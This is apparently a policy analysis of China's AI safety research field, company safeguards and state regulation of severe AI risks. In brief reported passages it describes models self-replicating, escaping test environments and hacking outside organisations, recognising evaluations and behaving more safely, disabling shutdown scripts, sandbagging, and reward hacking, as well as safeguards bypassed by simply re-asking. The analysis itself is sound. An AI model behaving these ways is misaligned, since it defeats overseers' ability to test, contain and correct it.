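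Agreements can change these reactions. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer members for the extra cost of complying. This gave countries a reason to join instead of leaving the work to others. With similar terms, an AI agreement might allow outreach in one country to increase effort in the others, but governments would have to be able to check who was complying.

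Finally, the model applies only if everyone wants the same thing. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to matters on which people disagree, such as genetic enhancement. Stopping an engineered pandemic clearly meets this condition, but "safety effort" in China does not, because the term there can also cover political censorship. A rise from 3 to 3.5 that came from stricter control of speech would not protect anyone from a pathogen.

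## Whether China has a safety research field that outsiders can work with

Outreach can increase safety work in China only if people there want to do it and have somewhere to do it. In 2023, the LessWrong writer guessed that 10 to 20 people there had jobs in safety research. That guess is now far out of date, though how far depends on what counts as safety research.

### Counting the papers

The broadest count of AI safety research is in *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. ETO used a trained classifier to find about 45,000 articles on AI safety, security and related concerns from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Of these, 12% had an author at a Chinese institution and 30% had one at an American institution. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the shares were 18% and 44%.

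By this count China is a distant second, and less prominent in safety than in AI as a whole. But Chinese safety articles were about as likely as American ones to be widely cited, with around 15% of each country's articles in the most-cited tenth. Home bias in citations probably raised both figures. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so China's true share of the total is somewhat higher.

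Stanford HAI counts responsible AI papers, a wider category than safety, at six conferences. In 2025 Chinese institutions had 812 of these papers and American ones 394. A year earlier the United States had led by 788 to 322.

Concordia AI uses the narrowest definition. Its database covers papers and preprints with a substantial Chinese contribution on the safety of frontier models (large models and AI for scientific research). Its 2024 survey found about six a month for most of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60 a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about American host Nathan Labenz's two-week visit. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce 50 to a few hundred a month.

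| Source | What it counts | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Safety articles, broadly defined | 2018–2023 | 12% | 30% |
| ETO | Most-cited tenth of those articles | 2018–2023 | 18% | 44% |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI papers at six conferences | 2024 | 322 | 788 |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI papers at six conferences | 2025 | 812 | 394 |
| Concordia AI | Frontier safety papers | Late 2023 to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 a month | Not counted |
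| Cognitive Revolution, from Concordia's database | Frontier safety papers | Mid-2026 | 50–60 a month | Not counted |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Twelve per cent of ETO's 45,000 articles is 5,400 over six years, or 75 a month, more than ten times the monthly figure Concordia found for 2023. ETO's broad definition includes a lot of work on small models, which Concordia excludes.

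The same exclusion makes the growth in Concordia's paper count look a little faster than it was. Many researchers who tested safety methods on small models in 2023 have since moved to large ones, so their work now enters the database and accounts for some of the rise from six papers a month to more than 50. The rest is probably real growth, since a switch of models can hardly explain all of an eightfold rise.

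### Why the American count halved

The reversal in Stanford HAI's counts of responsible AI papers is harder to explain. Stanford HAI calls it sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications and citations. China already had that lead in 2024, when American institutions had more than twice as many responsible AI papers as Chinese ones, so it can't account for a change within one year.

The totals make the swing look even stranger. The six conferences accepted 1,278 responsible AI papers in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025, an increase of 19%. Subtracting China's papers leaves 956 for 2024 and 709 for 2025, so the rest of the world's output would have had to fall by a quarter. The American count fell by exactly half.

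Some of the shift is probably real, since China has also overtaken the United States as a place of work for NeurIPS authors. But its lead there was only 1.2 to 1 in 2025, compared with 2.1 to 1 for responsible AI papers. The Trump administration's cuts to research grants may have discouraged some American authors, but researchers had submitted nearly all of the 2025 papers by May of that year, so the cuts came too late to have much effect.

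A change in how Stanford HAI assigns papers to countries could explain more. Its 2025 report gave 669 American and 268 Chinese papers for 2024. The 2026 report raised both by nearly a fifth but kept the total at 1,278, so the country data had changed while the set of papers apparently had not. A large block of papers with no country is an unlikely cause, because under full counting the top ten countries together had 1,811 credits for the 1,521 papers of 2025.

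The two years together give 1,182 American papers and 1,134 Chinese ones. Adding them is a crude fix, since any error in either year carries into the total, but "roughly level" fits the conference data better than a two-to-one lead for either country. These figures don't show which country does more safety research. Only 641 of the 2025 papers fell under security and safety, and Stanford HAI doesn't split that number by country.

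### Two studies from Fudan and a conference slide

The best-known Chinese safety experiments come from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (December 2024), the researchers gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, software tools and told them to make a separate running copy of themselves without human help. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for this ability in their own, stronger models. The "red line" refers to limits that Chinese and Western scientists had proposed at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

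The paper drew a lot of press attention, and its title overstates the result. The models copied themselves on a computer they were already running on. A model that escaped human control would also need to find other computers, pay for them and avoid being shut down. The UK AI Security Institute later built RepliBench, which tests these skills separately. A closed model would also have to steal its own weights, but anyone can already download Llama and Qwen, so the experiment is more worrying for open-weight models.

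In March 2025 the same group reported tests on 32 AI systems, 11 of which could replicate themselves. One of the 11 used a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists later Chinese attempts to quantify the risk, and Palisade Research, an American non-profit, has studied the same ability. Chinese researchers were therefore early to study a question that Western groups also take seriously.

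*Evaluation Faking* (May 2025), also from Fudan, followed up a chance finding from routine safety tests. A reasoning model sometimes worked out, with no hint, that it was being tested, and then behaved more safely. The researchers ran standard safety benchmarks on a range of models and used another program to search the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised the test. Reasoning models recognised tests 16% more often than other models. Giving a model a basic memory made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and raised its safety score by 19%.

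If stronger models recognise tests more often, safety scores are least reliable for the models that matter most. Anthropic has studied the same problem, and Cognitive Revolution presents the two lines of work as nearly equivalent. The finding also affects any plan for China and the United States to accept each other's test results, because both would rely on tests that a model might recognise.

A less finished project could matter more for open-weight models. At an event around the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese group presented a way to confine a model's hazardous knowledge to particular experts, the sub-networks that large models switch between. If the method works, a developer could turn those experts off, or remove them before releasing the weights. Anthropic and the American company AE Studio published a similar idea that month. Labenz could find no published paper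 on the Chinese version, so there are no results to judge.

Other Chinese work covers both universal dangers and local politics. Shanghai AI Lab built both SALAD-Bench and FLAMES, which tests for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony, according to Concordia AI. A foreign group could work with the lab on SALAD-Bench and decline to work on FLAMES.

### Where the researchers are

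In 2024 Concordia AI identified 11 key AI safety research groups in China. Each needed a senior author on at least three frontier safety papers in about a year. Most were at universities, and nearly all were in Beijing or Shanghai. Eight had a senior author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a top conference, or who was in a Stanford ranking of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. These honours were for earlier work, often on other topics, so they are better evidence that able people had entered the field than that their safety research was good.

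The groups working on safety also changed. Concordia dropped five from its 2023 list because they had since published too little on the subject, and added four. Output is now several times higher, so the list is probably longer, but a foreign partner should still check whether a group has kept publishing on safety.

| Institution | Safety work | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | Safety benchmarks, tests of frontier risks, a risk management framework | Government-backed, and builds its own models |
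| Tsinghua University | Attacks on models, alignment, AI policy, a new safety hub | CnAISDA's listed address and phone number |
| Peking University | Alignment, and how models represent beliefs | Public university |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Model testing, and a large annual conference | Government-backed, and a CnAISDA member |
| Fudan University | Self-replication, recognition of tests, watermarking | Public university |

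Shanghai AI Lab is probably the most important of these for anyone interested in testing. IAPS, an American think tank, notes in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* that the lab's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and that safety is not its stated focus. But the lab runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform that includes safety benchmarks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". Labenz found that people in China largely accept that their models are below that line.

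CnAISDA is less useful as a research partner than its name suggests, because it is a coalition that runs no tests of its own. The coalition structure saved the government from choosing among rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai that wanted the role. CnAISDA's best-known figures include Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and, less formally, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. According to Singer and colleagues, it had no formal secretariat in mid-2025. As a coalition, it probably depends on its members for money and staff. It can still bring people together, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes how CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety in 2025, where the head of a state think tank warned about chemical and biological misuse.

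Singer and colleagues think the government supports CnAISDA mainly to gain a voice in global discussions, and they expect CnAISDA to have its effect through the standing it gives its members. A foreign institute that wants an official channel should therefore talk to CnAISDA, and one that wants to run an experiment should go to a member laboratory.

Tsinghua's College of AI opened the newest institution, a safety hub, in July 2026. Speakers at the launch said it was modeled on Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two shared workplaces for safety researchers. They counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and said they wanted to send students abroad and host foreign residents. One founding board member is a European professor who is moving to Beijing. The invitation to foreign researchers is clear, but the hub is too new to have a record.

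### Professors in place of non-profits

In the United States, much of the safety field grew out of small non-profits that persuaded a few wealthy donors to support unpopular ideas for years. China has almost no equivalent, with Concordia AI the main exception. Chinese law puts charities under Party leadership and makes foreign grants difficult. Universities, by contrast, already have legal standing, state money, students and computers, and Chinese officials are used to taking advice from professors.

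Labenz credits China with bringing safety research into its universities faster than the United States did. Students can learn the subject from an established professor while earning an ordinary degree. Doing the research in universities also limits what people study and how openly they discuss it. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues discussed over lunch how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, or had read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to superintelligence. The professor said no to both and called *AI 2027* "too political".

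Chinese academics need conference papers to win promotion, which favours some kinds of safety work over others. Safety is a reasonable choice of field for them, since ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article 16. A new chatbot attack or benchmark can become a paper within months, but work that takes years, or that ends with a private warning to a company, does much less for an academic's career. Research into the inner workings of frontier models is slow and needs a lot of computing power. In 2024 Concordia found very little Chinese research of this kind, although Labenz lists several such papers from 2026.

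Funding is the hardest part to assess. According to Concordia AI, Chinese experts were discussing a minimum level of funding for safety research in 2024, which suggests they thought existing funding was too low. Most of the money presumably comes from the state through universities and laboratories, so the field can grow quickly if officials care about it and shrink if they stop. Foreign donors can't easily make up a shortfall, but they can offer things that Chinese universities value and officials are less likely to be suspicious of, such as visiting positions or joint papers.

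### What travels each way

Chinese researchers know Western safety work well. In 2021, Huang Tiejun, then director of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Gao Wen wrote about the risks of artificial general intelligence, drawing on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. At the Tsinghua launch in 2026, the research on display cited METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Labenz heard of a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read American safety discussions and write a daily report on them.

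The Chinese public can also read about AI safety. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026), a British diplomat on sabbatical, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western works: *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He found that 85% took no position and mostly summarised the argument seriously. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay probably each had more than a million readers.

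All four works are largely about rivalry between the United States and China, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and only 18% of those on Amodei's essay did. The financial outlet Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of that essay but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks editors made most of these cuts themselves, since the originals are freely available in China and some sources did discuss the rivalry.

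A neutral summary may show curiosity more than agreement, and Duff looked only at sources that had chosen to cover the essays. The study also came out in May 2026, four months before Amodei's essay on slowing down AI drew an angry response from Chinese state media and researchers. Still, the study weakens the idea that Chinese readers need foreigners to introduce them to AI risk. People who attend a dialogue or workshop will usually know the basic arguments, so visitors can start with details.

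Much less news of Chinese safety research reaches the West. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch. Language is only part of the reason, because the Fudan papers and many others are in English and free to read. English speakers can follow the field through Concordia AI's newsletter and paper database, or through the China AI Bulletin, which covers Chinese papers on alignment, robustness and testing. Most Western researchers don't seem to look. Reading this work would cost far less than a trip to Beijing, and it would show which groups are worth visiting.

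### Influence on companies

A strong research field does little for safety if companies ignore it, and there is little evidence that Chinese companies take it into account. The company teams on Concordia's 2024 list included Microsoft Research Asia, which is American-owned, and a ByteDance team whose safety research came from people based in the United States. The list had no groups at DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. More recent signs are better. In October 2026 Concordia reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from gaming their training rewards.

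Researchers have more influence through bodies that companies already deal with. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank and CnAISDA member, leads the main industry alliance and organised the safety commitments of December 2024. Another is Zhou Bowen's national standards group, whose parent committee's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and safety guardrails, according to Concordia AI. A test designed by Shanghai AI Lab could become mandatory for every company this way.

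That influence has limits. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing when companies renewed their commitments under CnAISDA's name in 2025. Several of the leading research groups work on the danger that advanced AI might escape human control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that this might happen but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

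Graduates may influence Chinese AI companies more than papers do. Andrew Yao's elite undergraduate programme at Tsinghua has supplied founders and staff to some of China's leading AI start-ups. A safety course or student fellowship at Tsinghua or Peking University would reach some of these companies' future engineers while they are still students and easier to meet.

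## Whether Chinese companies and the state act on severe AI risks

Chinese AI companies publish little about severe risks, and their models' safeguards have proved easy for both Chinese and foreign testers to get past. A few companies became more careful in 2026, mainly about hacking. Chinese officials now describe in some detail how AI might escape human control, but the rules they enforce still deal mostly with what chatbots tell the public.

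### How well the safeguards hold

Some of the most useful evidence comes from CAICT, the think tank of China's industry ministry, which published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in November 2025. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable, according to Concordia AI. People without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when tested with more advanced methods of getting round their safeguards. CAICT has little reason to make Chinese models look bad, so these results deserve a good deal of weight.

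Foreign testers have found similar weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI.

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could hack. One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measured how far a model got toward turning each into a working attack. The other was a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results:

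| | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target (of 41) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the break-in (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table compares ability only. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without objecting or being blocked by its safeguards. It completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it a way in, though nobody was defending the simulated network. Kimi K3 may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger American model whose public version refuses to help.

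Kimi K3 also escaped from one of the British institute's test environments, according to the American firm Frontier Security, quoted in The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. It didn't attack anyone else's systems, whereas models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, so poor containment isn't a particularly Chinese problem. Kimi K3's escape suggests that Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American companies. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether it is, as reported in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

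In late October, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported new curbs on cyber-offence in Kimi. Moonshot can apply these to its own service and later models, but not to the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

### Concordia's risk index

Concordia AI has a platform that runs the same tests on models from many developers. For each kind of danger, it measures how capable a model is and how safely it behaves, and combines the two into a Risk Index. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a lower Risk Index than a weaker model with poor safeguards.

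The first report, in late 2025, covered 15 developers and four dangers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk index reached by any model rose over one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low on all four. The indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell for cyberattacks.

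These percentages track a record high, which can't fall even if a company releases a dangerous model and fixes the problem in the next one. The 50% figure means that at least one new model was much worse on loss of control than any before it, not that the typical model had got worse.

In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that progress on preventing loss of control had stalled. In August AI Safety in China reported that the indices on Concordia's platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a second version of the platform about three weeks earlier, so new tests may explain part of the rise. Some of it is probably real, because Chinese models were getting better at hacking over the same months.

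### What the companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 models (3.6%), only nine of which had results published at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Counting every release probably makes the companies look worse than they are. A company that tested its best model and then released ten smaller versions without tests would score 9%. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison, and some companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

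SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding matters more than the 3.6% figure because it concerns the models most likely to cause severe harm.

Some Chinese companies have not published all that they promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai and other AI companies pledged to publish frameworks that set out which risks they would find intolerable and what they would do as a model approached those risks. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the pledge later. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers, none of which is Z.ai, MiniMax or 01.AI.

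The published frameworks also scored poorly, with a median of about 18%. A company that copied the best practices from all its competitors would still score only 54%. Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company follows it. Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, couldn't tell how far two of the five big American developers had put theirs into practice.

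In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave low grades to some American companies as well as Chinese ones. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− and DeepSeek got an F, while Meta got a D+, and Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral both got an F. The grades partly reflect how much a company discloses, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. Even so, comparing Chinese companies with only OpenAI and Anthropic means comparing them with the American companies that disclose the most.

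Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework for severe AI risks in 2025. It sets two thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should stop developing or deploying it. None of the recent models they tested had crossed a red line. But companies can ignore the red line. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can legally demand early access to companies' models, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them.

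### Whether safety is only compliance

Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. Graylin also heard in Shanghai that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities and that developers already found the existing rules burdensome. The lack of published tests fits this account, since no rule requires them.

The best counterexample is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests and worked with vetted security partners during the delay. No published Chinese rule seems to have required any of this, though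 officials could have asked for it privately.

Z.ai's two-week delay was short, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the lasting limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai can't require this for weights it has published, but the delay gave its partners a head start on repairing their software. The announcement was also good advertising because it showed customers how capable the model was.

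Recent signs of concern at Chinese companies are mostly about hacking, which can hurt their own customers and brings them American attention. They show some concern about loss of control too, but less. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times. In June Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to raise its score, is inevitable when developers train a model hard on an imperfect goal. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main reason its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July.

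If a Chinese company had a similar accident, the public might not hear about it. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules have, since 2025, required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law has no general disclosure requirement either, but OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down. Its website now directs readers to state databases for future findings.

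### How the regulator registers AI services

If companies mainly do what the rules require, the content of the rules matters a great deal. The main rules date from 2023 and cover generative AI services offered to the public in China. Before launching a service, a company runs the safety tests described in the national standard, sends the results and other documents to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and waits to be listed on the regulator's registry.

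The approval system at first amounted to licensing. Sheehan recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while officials wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Approval has since become more like registration, though company staff still spend many hours on the tests. Sheehan says the overwhelming majority of that time goes to political and social content.

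The registry also doesn't reliably show which models Chinese companies have released. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* points out that the registry lists many models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot under only three names: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. A company can apparently release a much more capable version without adding an entry, so foreign testers can't use the registry to find out which models officials have examined.

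The 2023 delays show that the state can hold up a release. Sheehan thinks the system the state built for censorship would let it deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country could. Officials would need to add tests for hacking to the ones companies already run, and treat a bad result on them as seriously as a bad result on a political test.

### Open weights and the limits of regulating services

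The registration rules apply to companies that offer a service in China, but not to the publication of model weights. If Moonshot registers its Kimi chatbot, the chatbot can check users' questions against a list of banned topics and block some answers, and the regulator can order changes. If Moonshot also publishes the weights, a start-up in California can run the model on its own computers without the filter, and Chinese officials have no control over that copy. The copy keeps the model's political training, but also any dangerous abilities.

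TC260, the national standards committee that oversees Zhou Bowen's AI safety group, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. The framework also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily check how their safeguards work.

Supporters of open weights can point to the attack on Hugging Face. According to Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, an American closed model refused to help the company defend itself because of safeguards meant to stop attackers, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

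Whether openly releasing a model does more good than harm depends on what the model can do. Defenders can use a model that can hack to find and fix software flaws, so releasing it has benefits if they have had time to prepare. A model that can help someone make a pathogen helps defenders much less, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software patch.

Beijing has so far allowed open-weight releases. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster concludes that officials didn't regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That conclusion holds only if they examined the models for severe risks first, which the registration system doesn't clearly require. Officials also have strong reasons to allow releases, since the Trivium China Podcast reports that about 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face build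 on Chinese ones.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed a middle course between banning open models and releasing them freely. They think open models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that this could change quickly if the models' abilities jump. According to Concordia AI, they suggest a permanent centre to assess open models and sort them into three tiers by ability and likely spread. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may adopt a tiered system.

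New export controls could restrict releases too. In July Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter controls on advanced models, while laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to close their weights. Concordia analysed the new AI export controls in October and concluded that they would not end open-weight releases. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* in July that the discussion of tighter controls might reflect a fear of losing technology more than a fear of dangerous AI. Controls meant to protect trade secrets would cover the most original models but could miss a dangerous one that used familiar methods.

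### "Loss of control" in official documents

In his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" (失控). Arcesati says this was the first time Xi was known to have used the phrase about AI specifically. In January he had used it about future technologies in general. He also called for new AI laws, systems to monitor risks and plans for emergencies. But he told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

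Officials soon built on the speech. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Two weeks later TC260 released its new framework under the CAC's guidance. One of the framework's principles repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring and emergency response, and adds that AI must always remain under human control.

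TC260 describes loss of control as a situation in which models may gain system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites reports of a model that altered or disabled the script meant to shut it down, and of models that did worse on purpose when they recognised a test. In the preface, it warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

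A November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could threaten human survival if it began to improve itself explosively. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk he had seen from such an authoritative outlet.

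### Control of AI or control by the Party

Analysts disagree about what Chinese officials mean by "control". Sceptics think the officials want AI to stay under the Party. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) calls China's AI rules an instrument of political control and points out that the 2023 rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Version 2.0 of the TC260 framework, from 2025, counted "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

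The other reading is that officials are worried about AI itself escaping control. The strongest evidence is how specific the new framework is. Its warning about a model that disables its own shutdown script can't be a disguised reference to censorship. Remler published in June, before Xi's speech and version 3.0, so he couldn't consider either. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, thinks Beijing saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese AI lagged, and has paid more attention to it as Chinese AI has caught up.

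Officials probably mean both. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote that version 2.0 was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily. Version 3.0 also lists illegal output and other countries' export controls among the safety risks, and makes promoting AI development the first priority. Arcesati found a third meaning, that people should keep their own judgment and power as AI spreads, in an essay the Party's theory journal published the day before Xi's speech.

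Since 2025, Chinese officials' documents have moved a long way toward the concerns of Western safety researchers. But the tests that companies must run before launch are still mostly about content, so the sceptical reading is more accurate about the enforced rules than about officials' views. Graylin expects proposals about terrorists' use of AI in hacking or weapons to get further in Beijing than proposals about loss of control.

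Remler's main recommendation doesn't depend on which reading is right. He wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June the department had published only three, all weeks or months late. Open weights make such assessments possible without Chinese cooperation.

### Turning warnings into rules

Version 3.0 of the framework isn't a regulation, and according to SemiAnalysis it puts no mandatory duties on companies whose models reach a given level of ability. It could still matter later, since the Carnegie Endowment noted that version 2.0 wasn't binding either but might show which technical standards and regulations were coming.

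Binding rules look closest for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and to leave final decisions to the user. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world, according to Outlook India.

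CAICT has moved more slowly. Its November 2025 report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control got a medium-to-low priority because it scored very high on severity but low on the other two. This method will always put off a catastrophe that seems unlikely soon, even if precautions take years to develop, though CAICT did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new topics, according to Concordia AI.

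A general AI law could do more, but progress has been slow. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. According to Concordia AI, a 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new requirements. In November 2026 the state planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation. Two groups of legal scholars have been working on drafts, and both now want the law to cover extreme risks.

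Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one of the groups, wants the law to include a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous system. He also wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse.

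## What contact with China has produced and what it has cost

Chinese officials' warnings about AI became much more specific between 2023 and 2026, and supporters of engagement give foreign contact some of the credit. Governments and scientists signed many statements in those years, but it is much harder to find cases where a statement led someone to test a model, delay a release or change a weapons system.

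### Official talks

The Bletchley declaration of November 2023 was the first major text on severe AI risk that both China and the United States signed. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it was not binding. On the summit's second day, ten governments and the European Union agreed with leading companies to test models before release, and China wasn't among them. China also did not sign the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul. In Paris in February 2025, it signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused to. Signatures at these summits are therefore poor evidence of how seriously a government takes the risks. Bletchley probably had more effect by leading to the British and American safety institutes, which made Chinese experts want one of their own, and to a scientific report that Chinese researchers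 help to write.

The Geneva talks of May 2024 ended without a joint text. The clearest result of official contact so far came six months later in Lima, where Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this agreement as a product of the Geneva dialogue. The commitment was new for China, but the United States had already made it in its 2022 nuclear policy and had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China had declined to endorse a broader declaration on military AI at a conference in Seoul in September 2024, so a direct request from Biden to Xi is a plausible reason it accepted the narrower commitment two months later.

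But no outsider can check the promise, and Beijing may have given up little by making it. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, says Beijing showed little interest in the subject until it noticed that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that talking had almost no downside. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to make the promise more demanding by adding Britain, France and Russia and by defining which uses of AI in nuclear command are unacceptable. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic.

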